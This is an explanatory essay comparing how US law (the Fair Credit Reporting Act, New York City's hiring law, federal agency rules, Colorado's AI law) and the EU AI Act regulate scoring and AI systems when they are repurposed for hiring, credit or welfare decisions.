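The Act has worked best with the credit bureaus, which cannot plausibly claim that it doesn't cover them. In 2003 Congress ordered the FTC to study the accuracy of credit reports. The agency's researchers helped 1,001 people check their reports and dispute errors. About one in five had a report corrected, and about one in twenty of the 1,001 had their credit score rise enough that they might have been offered a cheaper loan. The right to dispute errors therefore works for people who use it, but many errors had remained until researchers helped people look for them.

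The credit bureau Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action over a coding error that caused it to send lenders inaccurate credit scores for three weeks in 2022, according to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*.

The Act has also restricted changes of use in the other direction, from credit to marketing. Lenders can use credit files to choose who receives an offer, but it must be a "firm offer", which the lender will honour if the person meets the criteria used to select them. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an FTC order that stopped the credit bureau TransUnion from selling lists drawn from its credit files for other kinds of marketing. The information was still a consumer report because of the purpose for which the bureau had collected it, even though the buyers only wanted to send advertisements.

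### Data sold outside the definition

Marketing scores can resemble credit scores and still fall outside the Fair Credit Reporting Act. In a complaint to the FTC, the Center for Democracy and Technology said that Spokeo advertised "Credit Estimate" and "Wealth Level" ratings for millions of people. An advertiser that uses such a rating only to choose which offer to show someone is not formally deciding whether that person is eligible for anything, so the Act gives that person no right to see or dispute the rating. Yet a financial company could use the same rating to show one person a cheap credit card and another an expensive loan.

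A tool can fall outside the Act's definition of a consumer report even when employers use it for hiring. LinkedIn's "Reference Searches" helped employers find people who had worked at the same company as an applicant, so they could ask about the applicant. Some users claimed this had cost them jobs. Mintz's *LinkedIn’s “Reference Searches” Function Is Not a Consumer Report* (2015) reports that a judge found the Act did not cover the results. The decision is reasonable, since the search helped employers find references but did not assess the applicant. However, it left applicants without the Act's protections against an employer contacting the wrong people.

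In December 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes most of the rules under the Act, proposed a rule to close some of these gaps. The rule would have treated many data brokers as consumer reporting agencies, according to The Hill's *CFPB withdraws proposed rule cracking down on data brokers*. Information would have become a consumer report if a buyer used it to decide on eligibility, regardless of what the seller expected. Data on a person's credit history, credit score, debt payments or income would generally have counted as a consumer report whatever the buyer's purpose, so brokers could no longer have sold it freely for marketing.

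Brokers replied that the Act did not cover them. One critic quoted in American Banker's *CFPB kills proposal to rein in data brokers* said the bureau was trying to rewrite the law, which only Congress can do. The objection has some merit because the Act defines a consumer reporting agency partly by its purpose, and the proposal would have made that purpose matter less.

The bureau, under new leadership, withdrew the proposal on 15 May 2025. In *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2025), it explained that it was revising its interpretation of the Act, that the rule did not fit the current version of that interpretation, and that commenters had questioned its authority. A broker that sells data for marketing can therefore still argue that it is not responsible if buyers use the data for something else.

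### Are Eightfold's scores consumer reports?

Eightfold, a Californian company, sells hiring software to employers such as Microsoft and PayPal. In January 2026 two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued it under the 1970 Act and California law. Their lawyers at Outten & Golden and Towards Justice allege in the complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, that the software combines an applicant's details with data from the employer and from outside sources such as LinkedIn, and that a language model then scores the applicant from 0 to 5 for "likelihood of success". They say employers often discard low-ranked applications unread. The applicants argue that these scores are consumer reports, so they had a right to see and dispute them.

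National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026) points out that the lawsuit, unlike the case against Workday, does not claim that the software is biased. The applicants therefore don't need data on how the software treats different groups, which plaintiffs have struggled to get from Workday. The Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so damages for 100,000 applicants with one such violation each could total $10 million to $100 million.

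Fortune (2026) reported that Eightfold disputes the claims. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reported that the company, in its motion to dismiss, argued that it only makes software that employers build into their own systems to analyse information supplied by applicants. The case may depend on where the data come from. Software that only analyses what applicants supply looks more like a spreadsheet than a credit bureau, but Eightfold would look much more like a business that assembles reports on people if it added information from elsewhere.

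The CFPB made a similar distinction in 2024 guidance, which the complaint quotes. Under that guidance, a company that sells scores to employers could count as "assembling" or "evaluating" information if it used data from anyone other than the employer receiving the score. The bureau rescinded the guidance in May 2025, according to FindLaw. The rescission weakens the applicants' case somewhat, but the Act's wording has not changed, and the court has to interpret it for itself.

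The case moved from a state court to a federal one, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), and Eightfold filed a motion to dismiss in April. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), an opinion piece that opposes applying the Act to Eightfold, treated the question as undecided in June.

If the applicants win, the ruling would help people find and correct false information, but Eightfold would still not have to show that its scores predict job performance. The ruling would probably not help an applicant whose CV a recruiter pastes into a general chatbot, because the employer makes that assessment itself and no outside business has assembled a report on the applicant for sale.

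### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers "automated employment decision tools". An employer that uses one must get an independent bias audit of it every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the auditor does not have to test whether the tool identifies good workers.

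RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) quotes the law's definition of a tool, which covers "any computational process" derived from machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics. But the process must also produce a simple output, such as a score or ranking, that will "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules limit that phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

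The law therefore would not cover an employer that gave a score 30% of the weight and the interview and work history 35% each. Few employers set such exact weights, so most have to judge for themselves how much a score matters. Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement, because an employer that decides it is exempt does not have to publish anything.

For a 2024 study called *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job-seeker might. The students found 13 notices to candidates and 18 audits, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because some may have used no such tool and others may have decided that the law did not apply to theirs. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell these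 employers from those breaking the law.

New York City did little to check whether companies were following its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement. The city department responsible for the law had checked 32 companies and found one possible violation. The comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found 17, according to RiskTemplate. None of these violations was proven, but the gap is too large for a few borderline cases to explain. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints.

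Better inspections would help, but only to a limited extent. According to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI. Applicants to those employers do not know there is anything to complain about. The city could ease both problems by requiring employers that use a scoring tool but consider themselves exempt to say so and explain why.

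### "High-impact" systems in the US government

The White House budget office introduced something close to that requirement for federal agencies. Its April 2025 instructions call an AI system "high-impact" if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. They also list uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including deciding who can get government benefits and screening job applicants.

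An agency first checks whether its system is on the list. If it is, the agency's chief AI officer can still exempt it by finding that its output is not a principal basis for the decision and explaining why in writing. Without that exemption, the agency must test the system before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. The officer can waive some of these duties.

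Most federal agencies must also publish yearly inventories of their AI systems. In December 2024, under an earlier version of the policy with similar categories, they listed more than 1,700 uses and classed 227, about 13%, as affecting rights or safety. Much of what agencies list is routine office software, so a low share does not show that they were avoiding the rules.

The form for the 2025 inventories is more informative. It gives agencies three choices: high-impact, not high-impact, and "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". Anyone can see which systems an agency has removed from the category, which is impossible under New York's law. But if an agency justifies a removal by arguing that staff make the real decision, an outsider would also need to know how often staff depart from the system's output to check that argument, and the form does not collect that information.

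An agency can classify a system correctly and still not complete the required checks before using it. The Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory listed Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app used by immigration officers, as high-impact and already in use. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had not finished assessing the app's effects, although the policy calls for this before a system is used. The delay did not necessarily break the rules, because agencies had until April 2026 to bring existing systems into line.

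### Colorado's rewritten law

Colorado passed the most ambitious of these laws in 2024, then replaced it before it took effect. The original act would have required companies to manage the risks of "high-risk" AI systems and take care to prevent discrimination. It was due to start in February 2026, but the state postponed it to 30 June, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. A legal challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the new law further, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

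Colorado's new law covers software that processes personal data and produces outputs such as predictions or recommendations, if these "materially influence" a consequential decision. The fields it covers include jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and essential government services, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the law no longer includes the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Its main requirements are now notices, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*.

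One of the remaining duties directly concerns changes of use. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* explains that developers must tell the companies that use their software its intended uses and the types of data they used. A lender could then notice that a score it was about to buy was intended for marketing. But a developer can list lending as an intended use without proving that the software works well for that purpose, and a developer of a general-purpose model could list almost anything.

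Supporters of the replacement feared that the original duties would drive technology companies out of the state. Those duties never took effect, so there is no evidence of whether they would have driven companies away or prevented any discrimination.

The four rules also differ in how much a score has to matter before any duty applies.

| Rule | Required role of the information or output | Who first decides whether the rule applies |
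|---|---|---|
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | "A factor" in deciding eligibility | The company selling the information |
| New York City | "Substantially assist or replace" human judgement | The employer |
| US government agencies | "Principal basis" for a decision or action | The agency |
| Colorado, from 2027 | "Materially influence" a decision | The developer and the company using the software |

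The oldest rule has the lowest requirement and is the hardest to escape by pointing to a human decision-maker. Suppose a tool ranks 1,000 applicants, and recruiters may open any file but rarely look beyond the top 100. The employer can argue that the recruiters' judgement matters most. That is true for the people it hires, but the ranking decided the outcome for most of the other 900. Colorado's wording should make the employer's argument harder than New York's does, depending on how courts and officials interpret "materially". Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027, but Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* describes these as clarifying what companies must disclose.

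## Does the EU's sorting of AI by use catch a change of use?

Article 25 of the EU's AI Act covers changes of use. A bank that takes an AI system sold for marketing and uses it to judge borrowers can take on the legal duties of the company that built it. This happens only if the new use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses and, in practice, only if someone notices the change.

The main guide to that list is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, released for consultation on 19 May 2026. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A final version may also differ from the draft.

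### How a system becomes high-risk

The Act gives most duties to the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and fewer to the deployer, which uses the system in its work. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety parts of products such as lifts or medical devices. The others are high-risk because Annex III lists their use.

Annex III has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. Within each area, only the uses Annex III names are high-risk. The list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not a company's. It also includes setting prices for life and health insurance, but the European Commission excludes car and home insurance. If European car insurers began to price policies from credit records,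 as American insurers did in the 1990s, the high-risk rules would not apply. The Commission can add uses to the list under conditions set in the Act.

Whether a system has a listed use depends on its *intended purpose*, the use the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider must assess this before selling the system. Because sales material counts, a provider cannot advertise a score to recruiters and then rely on a disclaimer in the manual that the score is not for hiring.

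Under the Act, "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is a use outside a system's intended purpose that the provider could expect. Only providers of high-risk systems must plan for such misuse. A marketing tool is not high-risk, so its provider has no such duty, even if lenders could obviously use the tool to choose borrowers.

If a repurposed tool were classed as high-risk, its provider would have to produce much of the evidence that earlier users of such tools never had. The provider must examine what its data are supposed to measure and whether they suit the people and setting the system is meant for. It must also test the system, state its accuracy, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. However, the Act sets no minimum accuracy, and among Annex III systems only biometric ones may need an outside assessor. Providers of the other Annex III systems check their own compliance.

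### Exemptions and profiling

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that has a listed use but does not materially influence the decision. The system must do at least one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by year group
- improve work that a person has finished, such as polishing the style of a judge's draft
- detect patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's inconsistent marking, without replacing the earlier judgement unless a person properly reviews it
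- prepare for an assessment, for instance by indexing or translating documents.

None of these exemptions applies if the system *profiles* people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Almost any score that predicts what a person will do fits this definition, so a lender cannot exempt a default score by calling it preparatory.

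But profiling only removes the exemptions for systems already on the list. A marketing model that profiles millions of shoppers therefore stays outside the high-risk rules as long as its purpose is marketing.

A provider that exempts its system must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the reasons, overrule them, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The US federal inventories similarly show the systems that agencies have taken out of the "high-impact" category. But a provider registers nothing if it believes its system was never on the list, so an inspector could find a record of an exempted CV-sorting tool but not of a customer segmentation tool.

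### Who becomes the provider

Suppose a company sells a tool that predicts which customers will respond to an offer, and a bank uses those predictions to decide who gets a loan. Article 25 makes the bank the provider of a high-risk system, because it has changed the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk. The rule explicitly covers general-purpose systems. A company also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

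Once the bank becomes the provider, the seller stops being the provider of that particular system. But the bank may know little about how the tool works, so the seller has to help. Under an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), this help can include technical documents, a warning about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing.

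The seller owes none of this if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception is reasonable, because a company should not have to support a use it has ruled out. But it also gives every seller a reason to make such a statement, and a bank that ignores the statement takes on all the provider's duties without any right to the information it needs to carry them out.

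A company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for a high-risk system has a separate duty to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access it will give. Makers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A purchased data field, such as a household's marketing category, may not count as a component. If it doesn't, the seller has no duty to the provider under this rule.

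Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had duties that apply however their customers use the models. For example, they must provide documentation on a model's capabilities and limits to companies that build it into their own systems. This could help a bank rule out an unsuitable model, but the bank cannot learn from it how well the model predicts default among its own applicants.

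### When the duties apply

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending law, dated 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for high-risk systems in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the duties because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

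Providers of systems already on the market before the rules apply need to comply only if they significantly change the design. The amending law's preamble extends this exemption to later copies of the same type and model, so the date that matters is when the first copy went on sale. A hiring tool first sold to Dutch shops in early 2026 could therefore reach Romanian hospitals in 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements, if its design stayed the same. This makes sense for a machine, which works in much the same way anywhere, but not for a score applied to new people.

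The European Commission gives 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for systems intended for public authorities to comply. A police force or benefits agency that adopted a score before the rules applied could use it until then without the evidence that a new score would need.

### What the draft guidelines catch

If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote it. American officials reasoned similarly about Spokeo, which sold profiles to recruiters while stating in its terms that they were not for hiring.

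This could have large consequences for the makers of chatbots. The usage policies of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic restrict automated decisions about jobs and credit, but they generally allow such uses if a person reviews the output, so they do not exclude them. If the final guidelines keep this passage, the companies may have to either forbid these uses outright, in their advertising as well as their terms, or accept a provider's duties for them. The draft lists usage policies among the documents that help to define intended purpose, which would weaken any argument by the companies that these policies only restrain customers and do not promote anything.

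In the Commission's view, human involvement, even in the final decision, cannot change what a system is for, so it does not affect whether the use is on the list. It can support an exemption as evidence that a task is preparatory, but a provider cannot get an exemption just by requiring human review. New York's hiring law is much easier for employers to avoid, because a tool can fall outside it if the employer gives other factors enough weight.

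Dividing a tool into parts does not keep it out of the high-risk category either. The European Commission treats several AI systems as one when together they materially influence a decision about an individual. It gives the example of software for judges that extracts the facts of a claim, finds similar past cases and suggests wording for the ruling. A product that only extracted facts could be exempt, but the combined product is high-risk. The same applies to AI agents that work together.

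Targeted job advertising is also on the list, because it determines who learns about a vacancy. One example in the Commission's guidelines is a system that uses people's browsing patterns and characteristics to choose audiences on social media. This probably covers the kind of ad delivery that researchers tested on Facebook. An ad for nurses that appears on a nursing website because of the site's content is not covered, since any visitor can see it. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, will supervise the systems built into the largest online platforms.

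Since February 2025, the Act has banned the use of software that reads emotions from faces or voices in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices extend the workplace ban to job applicants. Elsewhere, the software is generally high-risk. A company that films people watching advertisements to see how they feel would therefore face the high-risk rules for that use, but would break the law by selling the same product for job interviews. The ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, which include facial expressions and the way a person types. An interview product that judges only the words of an applicant's answers is legal but high-risk.

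### What the draft guidelines leave out

Customer segmentation is the clearest gap for marketing tools. The European Commission excludes a system that groups customers to understand how they use services from the credit category. It gives pricing simulations as another example and adds that the outputs "may be used further downstream" but belong to an earlier step in the chain. This remark could apply to the simulations alone or to both examples.

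Two other passages limit the gap. A system that classifies customers for marketing stays outside the high-risk category only if the classification plays no part in assessing creditworthiness, and the rule on split systems would include a customer segment that materially influences decisions on individual loans. On the most consistent reading, the lender's whole credit system is high-risk, including the segment, but the company that created the segments for marketing is not a provider. The lender then has to justify an input it did not design, with whatever information the supplier agrees to give.

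Fraud detection has a broader exception. A system whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud is outside the credit category even if a lender uses its output to assess creditworthiness. Suppose the system flags 300 of 10,000 loan applications, 100 of the 300 are fraudulent, and the lender refuses all 300. The lender has turned away 200 honest applicants because of a score that was exempt from the evidence requirements for credit scores. The Commission's typical example is detecting forged payslips and identity cards, which banks have good reason to do, but the exception also covers software that looks for unusual behaviour in applications.

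The Act makes no such exception for public benefits. A system that flags benefit claims for possible fraud is high-risk, even if an official then investigates, because a flag can delay or suspend a payment. The same model could therefore be high-risk at a welfare agency but not at a bank. A fraud model that moves from banking into welfare, as Posidex's matching software did in India, would at least be subject to stricter rules in the EU.

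A system that only sets prices is also outside the credit category, even if it uses data from a credit assessment. If one system both assesses borrowers and sets their interest rates, the whole system is high-risk. A lender that uses separate systems must justify the credit score but not the pricing model, which might rely on a marketer's prediction of how high a price each customer will accept. If the pricing model sets a rate that a borrower can't afford, the borrower has in effect been refused credit.

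Language models will probably make the treatment of summaries more important. The Commission would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on health benefits, reasoning that the official must still review the relevant information. It would also exempt a tool that summarises an official's conversation with a claimant, if the official was there and can check the result. But elsewhere in the draft, the Commission refuses the procedural exemption to systems that sort material into "useful" and "less useful". A summary also does this, and it doesn't show the reader what was left out. Officials need such a tool mainly when they lack time to read every report, so they may miss a sentence that would have changed the decision.

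Predictions about places fall outside the law enforcement category if they do not profile individuals. A city could use burglary forecasts like PredPol's without any of the duties that apply to high-risk systems, even though the forecasts determine which residents meet the police most often.

### Five earlier cases under the EU rules

None of the five cases in the table arose under the AI Act, so the classifications assume that each system entered service in the EU after 2 December 2027. "Commission" means the draft guidelines describe a very similar system. "Inference" means the answer applies the Act or the draft guidelines to facts the Commission does not discuss.

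| Case | Classification | Who has the provider's duties | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| HART, with Mosaic as an input | High-risk | The police force | Commission for the classification, inference for the rest |
| Marketing score reused for credit | High-risk once it helps to assess borrowers | The lender, under Article 25 | Inference |
| Personality prediction in hiring | High-risk, with no exemption because it profiles people | The vendor if it sells to recruiters, otherwise probably the employer | Commission for scoring candidates, inference for the rest |
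| Record matching in welfare | High-risk if a match decides eligibility, possibly exempt if it only finds duplicates | The vendor or the agency, depending on who put the system into service for welfare | Inference from several Commission examples |
| Robodebt's income averaging | Probably not an AI system | Nobody | Inference |

HART is the easiest case to classify because it closely matches an example the European Commission gives, a system that scores young suspects in police detention on their risk of reoffending to help officers decide what to do with them. The Act bans predicting crime solely from a person's profile or personality, but HART would probably have escaped the ban because it assessed people who had already been arrested and relied mainly on their criminal records. As provider, Durham's police would have had to examine whether Mosaic data suited the task and whether it introduced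 bias. Experian's only possible duty would have been to enter into a written agreement with the force.

Record matching is harder to classify because two of the Commission's examples support different answers. The Commission would exempt a tool that checks an applicant's professional qualification against an official register and answers only "confirmed" or "not confirmed", leaving problems to staff. A vendor could argue that finding a claimant's name in a vehicle register is the same kind of factual check. But the Commission classes a system as high-risk if it compares a benefit application with outside databases and then generates a decision on eligibility. Telangana's software was much closer to the second example, because officials cancelled food cards on the basis of a match. The classification therefore depends on what the agency does with a match, which the vendor may not know when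 it sells the software.

Robodebt would probably have fallen outside the Act, which sorts systems by use only if they first meet its definition of AI. Under that definition, a system has to infer from its input how to generate an output, and the preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt divided a year's income by 26, which is such a rule. The European Commission also notes that the Act does not cover every automated decision system.

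Other EU law covers part of this gap. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts important decisions made solely by automated means, whether or not they involve AI. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender is the one who refuses the loan. The GDPR also limits the reuse of personal data for purposes incompatible with the original one. This limit addresses a change of use more directly than anything in the AI Act, but it does not require anyone to study whether a score built from the data predicts anything.

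### A recruiter and a chatbot

Suppose a recruiter at a small firm pastes 200 CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best ten. The firm has not approved this, and the chatbot's terms forbid using it for hiring. Ranking job applicants is a listed use, and it involves profiling, so no exemption applies.

If the chatbot's maker has clearly excluded hiring in all its material, the maker is not the provider of a hiring system. The firm would become the provider if it had changed the chatbot's intended purpose, but it is unclear whether it has. The Act defines intended purpose as the use that the *provider* states, and the recruiter has not altered the software or written new instructions. The request also fits the definition of misuse. On a strict reading, the recruiter has only misused a system that is still not high-risk, so nobody has a provider's duties.

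On a broader reading, using the chatbot to rank applicants is itself the change of purpose. This reading fits the aim of Article 25 better, because otherwise a firm could avoid a provider's duties by writing nothing down. The European Commission said in the draft that it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which would be the natural place to settle the question.

The firm is most likely the party formally responsible, even if it never authorised the recruiter to use the system this way. The Act defines a deployer as whoever uses a system "under its authority", so the firm could object that it gave no such authority. But the recruiter was doing the firm's work with the firm's applicants, and it would be strange if an employer could avoid responsibility by not asking how its staff choose candidates.

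The firm would then have to test a model it cannot inspect, document it, register it and tell the applicants about it. The chatbot's maker would not have to help, because it had forbidden using the chatbot this way. Hardly any small firm could do all this, so for most employers the rule amounts to a ban on ranking applicants with an ordinary chatbot. This may be sensible when nobody has validated the chatbot for that purpose, but the ban works only if someone finds out when an employer breaks it.

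The applicants see only a rejection, and there is no entry in the EU database. The chatbot's maker receives the CVs and could try to block such requests. It would have to distinguish them from requests by people who want help with their own CVs, a use the Commission places outside the list. Two hundred CVs in one conversation are easy to recognise, but a recruiter who pastes them in one at a time is hard to tell from a careers adviser.

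Supervision is also divided. The AI Office generally supervises a company that makes both the model and the chatbot, while firms that use the chatbot answer to a national authority. A rejected applicant who suspected a problem would probably complain to the national authority, but a company supervised by the AI Office may hold the best record of what happened.

The firm is in the best position to notice a change of use, because it can ask its recruiters, check its accounts and give staff an approved tool. It also has a duty concerning staff "AI literacy" that applies whatever it uses AI for. The original Act required organisations that use AI to ensure that their staff had enough of it, but the amended version requires them only to take measures to support it, not to guarantee any level. To spare small firms an administrative burden, lawmakers weakened one of the few provisions that could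 have stopped the recruiter in advance.

### Sorting by use or by capability

Before the Act was final, Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos argued in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023) that systems like ChatGPT do not fit a law based on intended purpose, because their makers do not build them for a particular context. The Commission's answer is to treat a use as intended unless the provider consistently excludes it. This covers providers that say nothing about a use, but it does less about customers who ignore a clear exclusion.

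In 2024, Sandra Wachter criticised the final Act for relying too heavily on companies to assess themselves and for its wide exceptions. New York's experience with its hiring law supports the first criticism. The EU gives its authorities more power to check than New York does, but they can only examine systems they know about.

The argument for sorting AI by use is that the harm depends on the use. The same wrong prediction might waste a stamp in one setting and lead to someone losing their home in another. Requiring everyone who sends out catalogues to produce the evidence needed for a bail tool would be expensive and pointless. A regulator also needs to know how a tool will be used before it can say what a good test would be. In *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer made the related argument that a developer could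 not realistically manage the risks of every possible use of a general-purpose model, so the strictest rules should apply to specific high-risk applications.

The main alternative is to regulate a model by what it can do. The EU already does this alongside its list of uses. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law, explains that the law regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability. The law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer then has to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning very large-scale harms, such as those from cyberattacks or biological weapons.

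These duties apply before anyone has chosen a use, so a customer cannot avoid them by misdescribing the use. They concern the developer's own organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), for instance, covers who at the developer should own, monitor and oversee systemic risks, and who should provide assurance about how the developer manages them. Such arrangements could prevent a disaster, but an employer could not learn from them whether the model picks good candidates.

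The amount of computation used in training is also only a rough guide to what a model can do. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, partly because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. A better measure of capability would remove that objection, but a threshold based on it would still miss weak tools, which also do harm when used for high-stakes decisions. On a rough estimate, training HART took about ten billion calculations, a quadrillionth of the EU's threshold. The personality scores, the health-cost tool and Telangana's matching software would also have fallen far below any threshold designed for the most capable models.

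Capability rules could still help with general-purpose models if lawmakers extended them beyond catastrophic risks. A regulator could require developers to test each new model on common high-stakes tasks, such as comparing CVs or explaining a loan refusal, and publish the results, even if their terms of use prohibit those tasks. This would reveal errors shared by employers that use the same model, which a regulator inspecting one employer at a time could easily miss. It would also give the small firm some evidence about the chatbot before its recruiter used it. But the developer would use its own prompts and sample of CVs, so an employer would still need to validate the model on its own vacancies and applicants.
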